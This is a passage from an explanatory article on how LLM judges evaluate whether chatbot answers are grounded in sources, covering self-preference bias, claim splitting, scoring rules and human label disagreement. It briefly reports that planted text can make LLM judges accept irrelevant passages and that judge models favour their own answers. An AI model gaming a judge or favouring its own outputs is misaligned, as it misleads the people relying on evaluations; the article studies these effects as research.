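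| Supported according to a judge with equal but unrelated error rates | 82% | 85% |

The filter has reduced the true rate of unsupported sentences from 20% to 12%, but the judge now measures a rate of zero because it can't detect any of those that remain. Another judge, with errors unrelated to this one's, would still flag some of them.

Tuning has a weaker form of the same effect. A developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the highest score selects partly for better answers and partly for answers that suit the judge's mistakes. Training on a judge's labels builds those mistakes into the system more directly. According to Balog and colleagues, Microsoft has acknowledged retraining parts of Bing on LLM-generated labels. Clarke and Dietz predict that LLM judges will agree less with people as more developers adopt such methods, even if nobody intends to cheat. Alaofi and colleagues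 showed in 2024 that text in an irrelevant passage can lead many LLM judges to accept it, so people who write documents can exploit judges too.

### Self-preference

A system may also share its judge's mistakes because the judge model, or a related one, wrote the system's answers. Researchers call the resulting advantage self-preference. It is hard to measure because a strong model that rates its own answers highly may be right.

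Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how an obvious method goes wrong. They had four families of older open models judge pairs of answers, and measured how often each judge supported each family. Qwen 2.5 supported Qwen answers 62% of the time, while Yi 1.5 supported Yi answers only 50% of the time. Qwen therefore looks biased and Yi doesn't. But the other judges also supported Qwen answers more often, because they were better. The right comparison is between judges of the same answers:

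- Qwen answers got 62.0% support from Qwen and 54.4% from the other judges.
- Yi answers got 49.7% support from Yi and 42.1% from the other judges.

Both families gained 7.6 percentage points from their own judge, and the average gain over all four families was 6.7 points. Controlling for human preferences on a subset of the answers didn't reduce the effect. Familiar wording may explain much of it, since text from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

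Current models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. The criteria included the quality of sources and how easily a reader could verify the answer. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. A shift of that size can change which model ranks first. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect. The study compares LLM judges only with each other, so it doesn't show whose rankings a doctor would agree with.

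Tasks with checkable answers let researchers separate bias from good judgment. Chen and colleagues found that when strong models chose their own answer over another model's, they were mostly right. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, about 97% of the choices that Qwen2.5 72B made in its own favour were justified. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

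Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that even this may not be self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Most judges supported the substitute about as often as their own answer, and on average only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. More remained for some larger models. On factual questions, Qwen2.5 72B had favoured its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62%, and 19 percentage points of that remained after the correction.

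These results are compatible with those of Awuni and Ansari. Roytburg and colleagues show that much of what earlier studies called self-preference is poor judging, which also benefits other models that fail the same questions. The smaller remainder can still distort a comparison because it benefits only one of the models being compared.

Most of this research concerns general answer quality, mathematics or factual knowledge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the nearest evidence for grounding judges, which often make a separate yes-or-no decision about each sentence. In that study, judges decided whether answers met individual criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark it as met if they had written the answer. Precise criteria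 therefore don't remove self-preference. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

Using a judge from a different company than the model being tested avoids direct self-preference, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different providers. A system built on one of these models may therefore gain an unfair advantage when another one grades it.

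## How does a grounding judge reach its verdict?

A typical grounding judge works in four steps. It splits an answer into sentences or smaller claims, pairs each with a source, decides whether the source supports it, and combines these decisions into a score. Some judges skip the splitting and read the whole answer at once. Every step can introduce mistakes. Judges also combine decisions in different ways, so two judges that make the same decision about every sentence can still report very different hallucination rates.

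### Splitting the answer

Suppose a chatbot cites the old travel page for the sentence "Most parties need five to nine days, and January is the best month to climb." The page supports only the first half. A judge that gives the whole sentence a single yes or no must either pass the unsupported claim about January or reject the supported claim about the number of days.

*FActScore* (2023) popularised breaking a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Its score is the share of these facts that a chosen source supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that this method avoids subjective labels for partial support but gives every fact the same weight.

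A claim can lose its context when the judge splits it from its sentence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that John Smith supported government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. A splitter might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations". If a judge then finds that he opposes regulating healthcare, it may call the claim false, although the original sentence was right. Missing context can also make a judge accept a claim based on irrelevant evidence. "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about the architect of Trump's immigration policies, but a page about a Miller who designs buildings would seem to support it.

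The obvious remedy, putting the context back into the claim, means that the claim is no longer a single fact. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) shows how "He was a director" can become "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", so that the judge also has to rule on the 1930s. If the context is instead added before the text is split into claims, several sentences may produce the same claim, such as that Tarantino is an American filmmaker, and the score counts it each time.

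How a text is split into claims and how context is added to them can change the score a lot. Wanner and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to judge the same set of biographies, written by 12 language models, under different conditions. The average score was 33% when the claims had no added context and 46% when they did. When the judge received each claim and its context separately, the score was between 42% and 62%, depending on how the text had been split.

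Splitting can also distort or drop content, and the judge can't catch a false statement that the splitter dropped. Metropolitansky and Larson ran several splitting methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, all with GPT-4o. With Wanner and colleagues' method, 89% of the claims followed from the original text, and the claims covered 92% of the checkable information. The figures were 99% and 56% for VeriScore, and 99% and 88% for Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify. Claimify discards a sentence if the context doesn't settle what it means, which avoids guessing but leaves the sentence unchecked.

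Some recent checks are more reassuring. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people reviewed 410 claims and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that a reader couldn't understand without context. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking veterinary answers, had problems with 11 of 120 text segments, but correcting them barely changed the scores. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends deleting any claim that the original sentence doesn't support.

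It isn't clear that splitting sentences is worth the trouble when the source is already known. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that it raised GPT-4's average accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled the cost. Splitting a whole summary may help small models more. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), four of the five trained verifiers with under a billion parameters did better on separate claims than on whole summaries, while the two larger ones did better on whole summaries.

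### Pairing each claim with a source

The next step is to choose what the judge reads alongside the claim. In the TREC 2024 evaluation, Thakur and colleagues showed GPT-4o one sentence and its first cited passage. MiniCheck compares a sentence with each of its documents in turn and accepts the sentence if any document supports it.

Both approaches can fail when the evidence is spread out. Suppose the sentence about the days and January cites the travel page for the first half and a weather guide for the second. The two sources together support the whole sentence. But the TREC judge would see only the travel page and should answer "partial support", and MiniCheck should reject the sentence because neither source is enough by itself. (A developer could join the documents before running MiniCheck, though its creators found this unnecessary on their data.)

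Splitting the sentence into smaller claims would solve the problem here if the judge then checked each claim against the right source. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested splitting on fact-checking tasks. Splitting helped when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. When the smaller claims all came with the evidence for the original claim, splitting made almost no difference on the same data and made results worse on another dataset.

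### Small trained verifiers

The judges that need the least compute are small models that only compare two texts. Many are entailment classifiers, trained on pairs of texts labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A grounding judge treats a sentence as unsupported if it contradicts the source or simply doesn't follow from it. "Kilimanjaro is the highest mountain in Africa" is unsupported because it doesn't follow from the travel page, even though the page doesn't contradict it.

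MiniCheck argues that earlier verifiers of this kind missed some of the facts in a sentence and were poor at combining evidence from different parts of a source. In one example, a summary reports that airlines say weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the source interview, the critic accepts the point about the weather and disputes only the one about labour. To reject the summary, a verifier has to identify its claim about the weather and connect it with a remark later in the interview.

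They therefore had larger models write training examples that require both skills:

- GPT-3.5 splits a claim into its atomic facts.
- For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
- GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences, and so supports the claim.
- GPT-4 writes further versions, each leaving out one of the sentences, so that one fact usually loses its support.

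The supporting and unsupporting documents are nearly the same, so the verifier can't succeed by matching topic or wording. Other examples are made by removing one sentence at a time from real documents. The best version of MiniCheck is a 770-million-parameter model trained on about 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. It scores each sentence from 0 to 1 and passes those above 0.5. In 2024 it came close to GPT-4's accuracy at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. It doesn't explain its scores, so when it rejects a sentence with four facts, the user has to work out which one is unsupported.

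### Prompted judges

A general-purpose model can judge grounding without special training, but its verdicts depend heavily on the instructions. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tried seven prompts on 402 responses that people had already labelled. These are three of the results for GPT-4o:

| Prompt | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses rejected |
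|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 94% | 1% |
| A label for every sentence | 32% | 17% |
| A label for every sentence, with a double-check | 18% | 39% |

Only about 13% of the responses were ungrounded, so the first column is imprecise, but the differences are too large to be due to that imprecision. With the second prompt, the model must label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradicted, or not in need of support (such as a greeting). It must explain each label and, for supported and contradicted sentences, quote the evidence. It must also be very strict and not use world knowledge unless it is trivial. This prompt was the best of the seven for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

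Tamber and colleagues' judge, FaithJudge, relies on examples instead of stricter instructions. Its prompt includes other summaries of the same article, in which people have marked the hallucinations and the relevant parts of the source. The examples come from FaithBench, a set of 75 articles, each summarized by ten different models. In tests, the judge graded one summary of an article with the other nine and their annotations as examples. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with the human labels much more often with these examples than without them.

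The examples show the judge which mistakes people have already found in summaries of that article, and other systems may well make the same ones. Because the method needs these annotations, a developer can use it to compare new models on the annotated articles, but not to check an answer about a document that nobody has annotated.

FaithBench also labels hallucinations "benign" if they are absent from the article but supported by world knowledge, like the sentence about Africa's highest mountain. A strict grounding judge should reject all 84 summaries whose worst fault was a benign hallucination, but FaithJudge with o3-mini passed 50 of them when it had to give a yes-or-no verdict.

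### The FACTS panel

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark combines the verdicts of several prompted judges. Each test has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request, and an instruction to use only that document. The judges read the document and the whole response. The response fails if any claim that needs support lacks it.

The first version, from January 2025, used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. A model's score was the share of its responses that each judge passed, averaged over the judges. Jacovi and colleagues used three judges to limit the effect of self-preference, which was about 3% in this case.

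A system could do well on this test by saying almost nothing. Asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, it could reply that wind is clean and renewable but has some challenges, which is fully grounded but nearly useless. FActScore has the same weakness, since it leaves out refusals and doesn't penalise an answer for containing few facts. To catch such answers, FACTS has the judges decide separately whether a response addresses the request, and counts it as a failure if it doesn't. In the first version, all three judges had to agree before they disqualified a response. Disqualifying responses lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first to second place.

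*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2, released in December 2025. It uses the same requests and documents as the first version, but with a revised prompt and only two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The top score was 83.6% in the first version and 74.2% in version 2, where Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%.

The lower scores probably result from stricter judges rather than from newer models hallucinating more. GPT-5 with the new prompt accepted 73% of the responses that people had labeled as grounded, while GPT-4o with the old prompt had accepted 88%. Scores from the two versions of the judge are therefore not comparable.

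### From verdicts to a score

Suppose the chatbot's full answer about Kilimanjaro is:

1. Most parties need five to nine days, and January is the best month to climb. (Cites the travel page.)
2. The summit is 5,895 metres high. (Cites the travel page.)
3. Kilimanjaro is the highest mountain in Africa. (No citation.)

The page partly supports the first sentence, fully supports the second and doesn't support the third. Even if a judge gets all of this right, the score depends on the scoring rule. TREC's weighted precision and recall give half credit for partial support. An average over claims counts the first sentence as two claims and each of the others as one.

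| Rule | Calculation | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | one fault fails the answer | 0% | 100% |
| Average over sentences, partial support counts as none | 1 / 3 | 33% | 67% |
| Average over claims | 2 / 4 | 50% | 50% |
| TREC weighted recall | (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Average over sentences, partial support counts as full | 2 / 3 | 67% | 33% |
| TREC weighted precision | (0.5 + 1) / 2 | 75% | 25% |

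A developer could call any figure in the last column a hallucination rate.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, which FACTS uses, one unsupported sentence fails the whole answer. This makes sense if one false statement could do serious harm, but it penalises long answers. If each sentence has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, 14% of three-sentence answers will fail, and 64% of twenty-sentence answers. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found that people who label whole summaries don't always follow the rule.

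Averaging over claims has no such problem with length, but the score depends on how the splitter divides the answer into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that there is no natural place to stop splitting, since a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California also implies that California exists. If the splitter also extracted "Kilimanjaro is a mountain" from the third sentence, the answer's score would rise from 50% to 60%. Wanner and colleagues' method extracted claims like this, including "Schindler's List is a film".

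Weighted precision ignores uncited sentences, so it would stay at 0.75 if the chatbot added ten more of them, while weighted recall would fall from 0.5 to 0.12. But recall is too strict, because it penalises every uncited sentence, even "Good luck with your climb!", which the FACTS judges would ignore.

The choice of rule can also change which system ranks first. Suppose two systems write ten-sentence answers. System A has one unsupported sentence in every answer. Half of system B's answers are fully supported, and the other half have four unsupported sentences each. Averaged over sentences, A scores 90% and B scores 80%, but under the all-or-nothing rule A scores 0% and B scores 50%.

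## How far do people agree on what is grounded?

People don't always agree on which statements a source supports, though the scores for the Kilimanjaro answer assumed they do. If the chatbot had written that the climb takes "about a week", some annotators would call that supported and others wouldn't, because the travel page gives five to nine days. People should find it easier to agree about grounding than about relevance, because they can check the source and don't need to guess what a user wants. But they still disagree enough to change hallucination rates and the ranking of judges.

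### Questionable and benign hallucinations

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had 11 annotators mark the hallucinations in 660 summaries, ten for each of 66 source texts. (The version that Tamber and colleagues used has 75.) Most of the annotators were specialists in hallucination detection. The summaries were mostly ones on which automatic detectors disagreed, so they are much harder to label than a random sample. The annotators sorted hallucinations into three types:

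- Unwanted: a clear hallucination that readers would not welcome. The source says that penguins cannot fly, and the summary says that no birds can.
- Benign: supported by common sense or world knowledge, as described earlier. The source mentions President Biden, and the summary calls him Joe Biden.
- Questionable: people may differ on whether it is a hallucination at all. The source says a train was 2 hours 45 minutes late, and the summary says almost 3 hours.

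Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.75 for the labels "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.68 when benign hallucinations counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third category. These figures seem to be for the labels after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. Alpha was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round, when the annotators worked alone.

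The choice of which types to count has a large effect on the hallucination rate:

| System | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 70% | 80% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of the ten systems if only unwanted hallucinations count, but joint seventh if all hallucinations count. In more than a fifth of its summaries, the worst hallucination was benign. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the reader wants a strict summary or a helpful one.

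### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for wrong and ambiguous labels in 14 existing benchmarks. They took statements with their source documents and used an LLM to discard statements that nobody could check, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." Four LLMs then judged the remaining 1,749 items. If a model contradicted the human label and three more LLM judges found no fault in its reasoning, two of the researchers read the item and that reasoning, then decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

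The researchers read 344 items this way and found that 117 had the wrong label (6.7% of the 1,749), 159 were ambiguous (9.1%), and the model was wrong on 68. The two readers at first agreed on only 52.4% of the items, so they reviewed many of their disagreements to correct mistakes.

Both percentages are probably too low for these 1,749 items, because nobody read the ones where all four models agreed with the label. They are also a poor guide to the original benchmarks, since the first filter had removed around 42% of the statements.

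Seo and colleagues sorted nearly all the ambiguous items into four kinds:

| Kind | Share | Source | Statement | What is debatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 38% | Describes a fashion photographer called Richardson | Terry Richardson is a famous photographer | Whether this is the same Richardson |
| Linguistic | 30% | A betting company says that its tweet was a joke and that it meant no offence | The company apologises for the tweet | Whether that is an apology |
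| Knowledge | 20% | Lists the phonetic symbol ɲ among the consonants of the Araona language | Araona has the Spanish ñ | Whether the judge may use the outside knowledge that ɲ and ñ are the same sound |
| Numerical | 10% | The average American man weighs 197.9 pounds | He weighs around 198 pounds | Whether rounding is acceptable |

Few people would call the statement about 198 pounds false, but how much inference the judge may make in such cases is debatable. An explicit rule could settle many of them, but benchmarks have adopted different rules. If a summary adds a first name that the source doesn't give, FaithBench's guidelines classify it as a benign hallucination, and Seo and colleagues classify it as ambiguous. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) counts it as an error. A judge that handles first names consistently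 will therefore disagree with at least some of these labels. Rules are less help with linguistic ambiguity, because no guideline can list every phrase that might or might not be an apology.

### How cleaner labels changed the ranking of judges

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous items, and compared nine judges' scores before and after these changes. They used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements. Each F1 score combines the share of statements with that label that the judge finds and how often the judge is right when it gives that label. The table shows the five judges that scored highest with the original labels. "R1-distilled" models were trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

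| Judge | Original labels | Cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 32B, R1-distilled | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, R1-distilled | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

All five scores rose, but MiniCheck (a larger version of the small trained verifier described earlier) gained the least and fell from second place to fifth. On the ambiguous items, it had matched the original labels better than any other judge, scoring 31 compared with 9 for o1. Part of its earlier high rank therefore came from items with no clear right answer.

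The cleaning may also have favoured prompted LLMs. An item could be corrected or removed only if at least one of four prompted LLMs had disagreed with its label. If only MiniCheck disagreed with a wrong label, the label stayed and MiniCheck was marked wrong. Seo and colleagues left the four LLMs out of the comparison to avoid bias, but two of the four are OpenAI models, and o1, also from OpenAI, may make similar judgments. The change in rank shows that such comparisons are sensitive to the labels, but it is weaker evidence that MiniCheck is really the fifth-best judge.

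### One unsupported sentence in a good summary

Most benchmarks apply the all-or-nothing rule to summaries. Zhang and colleagues tested whether human labels for whole summaries follow it. They had five open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judge each sentence separately. They then combined the verdicts using the minimum, which applies the rule by giving a summary 0 if any sentence is unsupported, and the mean, which is the share of supported sentences.

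If people apply the strict rule and the judges are accurate enough, the human labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean. They often correlated better with the mean, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call averaging bias. The table gives the correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3 32B.

| Benchmark | Minimum | Mean | Judges for which the mean did better | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
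|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 |

The last column comes from a manual check of summaries labeled "faithful" even though all five judges had flagged the same sentence or sentences. One researcher reread up to 25 such summaries per benchmark and confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported, so some of the labels are wrong.

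It is less certain that people judge a summary by averaging over its sentences. A judge's mistake on one sentence can flip the minimum but hardly moves the mean, so inaccurate judges could produce the same pattern even if people don't average. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes a judge could make before this became a problem, and estimated that all five judges made fewer. For AggreFact-CNN, the limit was 17.5% of sentences and the estimates were 12% to 16%. But those estimates come from only 25 summaries, and their margins of error extend well past the limit.

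The two benchmarks with the clearest results, HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, also have problems. HaluEval's creators assumed that existing reference summaries were faithful and had ChatGPT write unfaithful ones, so the labels don't come from annotators and can't show how people judge a summary. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers and claims rather than summaries, and a researcher who labelled a sample of its sentences found 54% too unclear or fragmentary to use. On the other two benchmarks, the gap for the largest judge is only 0.01 or 0.02. Zhang and colleagues show in a simulation that a gap this small is possible even if about half the labels follow an average. The small gaps therefore don't rule out averaging, but they aren't much evidence for it either.

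A follow-up test on single sentences is more convincing, because people had labelled each sentence directly. Zhang and colleagues split about 10,000 of these sentences into smaller claims and had the same five models judge each claim. For every judge and on both datasets, the human label correlated better with the mean of the judge's scores for a sentence's claims than with the lowest score. With Qwen3 32B, the correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.34 for the minimum on one dataset, and 0.28 and 0.20 on the other. The researchers also reread 20 sentences that people had passed but all five judges had faulted, and confirmed an error in nine. One of the nine said that a resolution had passed unanimously, when the source said only that "the ayes have it".

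The annotator may have noticed "unanimously" and accepted it because the rest was right, or may have missed it. The correlations look the same in both cases, but a clearer rule would help with the first and labelling smaller pieces of text would help with the second.

### Did people miss errors, or did the models persuade them?

When people recheck disputed labels, they often side with the model. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for hallucinations in two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each model gave a reason and quoted the first hallucination it found. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval.

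When both models contradicted the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 on SummEval (87%). The original annotators may have missed errors. But the adjudicators could see the models' reasons and quotations, which may have swayed them. They also relied on their own ideas of what a hallucination is. If they still disagreed after discussing a case, a majority vote decided it, and each model had one of the five votes.

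The results can be regrouped by whether the adjudicators saw a quoted hallucination:

| What the models reported | Cases | Final label "hallucinated" |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model quoted a hallucination | 101 | 94 (93%) |
| Neither model did, but the original label was "hallucinated" | 40 | 13 (about a third) |

The adjudicators did not simply follow the models. They sided with GPT-5 Mini in only 4 of the 22 cases where it alone disagreed. In most of the 22, it had passed a summary that Gemini and the original label had faulted. The adjudicators nearly always accepted a specific claim of error, whichever model made it. This fits both explanations, because a quotation helps people find a real error but also draws attention to a trivial one.

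*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence of missed errors, because it hid the models' verdicts from the people checking the labels. The study combined the verdicts of four LLMs, including GPT-4, on 640 items from four grounding datasets. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two experts relabelled the item without seeing either verdict. The experts found that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. They agreed with the models in about 84 of 182 disputes, or 46%. This is far below the 83% in Atasoy and colleagues' study (70 of 84 cases), but Nahum, Calderon and colleagues used older models and different datasets, so the gap doesn't measure how much seeing a model's verdict sways people.

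*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how an LLM's suggestions change people's labels, in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. The workers labelled the themes in quotes from community discussions, such as mistrust of vaccines, and some of them saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested. The workers' majority labels included 40% of GPT-4's labels when they had no suggestions and 81% to 87% when they did. GPT-4's own labels were the same throughout, but its average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers scored it against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions made the workers more confident but not faster.

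Themes are more subjective than grounding, so this effect is probably larger than it would be for a trained annotator checking a date. Some grounding errors are easy for anyone to confirm once someone has pointed them out. In one example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, a summary gives the ages of both Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin as 39, but Armstrong was 38 according to the source. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had an LLM suggest possible errors in summaries and reviewed the suggestions themselves. Of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had called consistent, 128 contained errors. They also dropped 181 summaries because they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was right, and a persuasive explanation could matter most in these cases.

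So both explanations are probably right. People miss many errors, as Nahum and colleagues' blind review shows, and using a model to flag them makes the labels more complete. But when reviewers can see the model's argument, the share of disputes they settle in its favor is not a fair estimate of how often it is right. This also applies to the 117 wrong labels that Seo and colleagues found, because their readers saw the model's reasoning too. Researchers could measure how much seeing the argument affects judgments of grounding by showing it to a random half of the reviewers.

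### What agreement with human labels can show

High agreement shows that a judge makes much the same decisions as the annotators, including their mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported and the annotators miss 30 of them. A perfect judge would flag all 100, but it would agree with the labels only 97% of the time because the 30 missed sentences would count as false alarms. A judge that missed only those 30 would agree 100% of the time. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about averaging, which can make one bad sentence count for less and so match lenient labels better than a strict judge does.

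Disagreement is also hard to interpret without looking at the cases. Seo and colleagues examined 344 disputes and found that only 68 were clear mistakes by the model. Judges also look worse on a benchmark made of hard cases. The best of 12 detectors had a balanced accuracy of only 58% on FaithBench, but Bao and colleagues chose its summaries because several of these detectors disagreed about them.

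Judges and annotators sometimes answer different questions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), people decided whether answers to general-knowledge questions were factually correct. Two annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81. LLM judges that checked the answers against a short reference answer tended to reject true details that the reference didn't mention. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement with people improved when the prompt asked about factual correctness instead. In grounding tasks, annotators can cause the mismatch by passing a true sentence that the source doesn't support.

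More annotators help with some of these problems. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark in which two people label each sentence, and up to four more join if those two disagree. A majority vote corrects many individual mistakes, but not those that most annotators make. On an ambiguous sentence, it only shows which reading more annotators chose.

To find out how often an automated judge is right, people need to recheck a sample of its cases against a written rule without seeing its verdicts. The sample should include cases where the judge and the original label agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss errors they share.

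## How accurate are grounding judges?

Grounding judges agree with people moderately well on single verdicts, and better on which systems stay closest to their sources. Some judges flag too many statements as unsupported, and others flag too few. The same judge can flag too many on one kind of text and too few on another, so its error rate on one dataset poorly predicts its error rate on the next.

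### GPT-4o against NIST's assessors

For the TREC 2024 support study, Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of NIST's assessors on answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. For 22 of the questions, the assessors graded from scratch 6,742 pairs, each made up of a sentence and the passage it cited. The table shows how GPT-4o's grades for these pairs compare with the assessors'. Thakur and colleagues report five of the nine inner percentages, and the other four are calculated from their label counts.

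| | GPT-4o: full support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: full support | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
| Assessor: partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
| Assessor: none | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| Total | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 100% |

The diagonal adds up to the 56% agreement reported earlier. The totals are enough to calculate the agreement expected by chance, and from that kappa:

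chance = 0.408 × 0.461 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.347 × 0.180 = 0.34

kappa = (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.33

GPT-4o graded higher than the assessor in about 31% of pairs and lower in about 13%. The most common disagreement was over passages in which the assessor found no support and GPT-4o found some. How much this matters depends on how the grades are used. A tool that used GPT-4o's grades to flag only citations with no support would have caught 39% of those the assessors put in that category. A tool that flagged everything short of full support would have caught about three quarters of the citations the assessors graded below full support, and passed about three quarters of those they considered fully supported.

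For the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72%, and the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.57. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because suggested labels influence people (see the previous section) and the questions were different. Seeing the label seems to have mainly reduced disagreements that involved partial support. The share of pairs where GPT-4o found full support and the assessor found none was no lower than when assessors didn't see the label (6.3%, compared with 5.9%).

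The ranking of systems was much more reliable than the individual grades. The tau of over 0.79 reported earlier applies to both weighted precision and weighted recall, in both parts of the study.

### The 537 disputed pairs

To find out who was right, Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 disagreements, about 15 per question. A person who had not taken part in the original grading then graded these pairs from scratch.

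| Original grading | Matched the assessor | Matched GPT-4o | Kappa with the assessor | Kappa with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 31% | 51% | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| After seeing GPT-4o's label | 37% | 52% | 0.07 | 0.27 |

These kappas cover only pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had already disagreed, so a third person could match at most one of them each time. The −0.03 therefore doesn't show that two people agree about grounding no better than chance. Suppose two assessors give the same yes-or-no label to 90 of 100 sentences, and a third person regrades only the other 10, siding with each assessor five times. The third person's kappa with either assessor on those 10 could easily be 0. But if they also accept the 90 undisputed labels, they agree with each assessor on 95% of the sentences.

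The disputed pairs show whether the third person agreed more with the assessors or with GPT-4o. Where the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, a third person would match both or neither, so those pairs can't favour either side. Disputes made up 44% of the pairs graded from scratch, and in these disputes the third person sided with GPT-4o 20 percentage points more often than with the assessors. Over all the pairs graded from scratch, the third person would therefore have agreed with GPT-4o about 9 points more often (0.44 × 20). This figure is approximate because the sample included the same number of disputes from each question. The overall level of agreement is unknown because nobody regraded the undisputed pairs.

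Some of the assessors' labels were clearly mistakes. One answer stated that Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage gives both ages and calls the romance age-appropriate, yet the assessor labeled it as no support. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o's typical mistakes were treating police and security specialists as the same thing, ignoring information at the end of an answer sentence, and labeling passages as partial support when they shared only a theme with the sentence.

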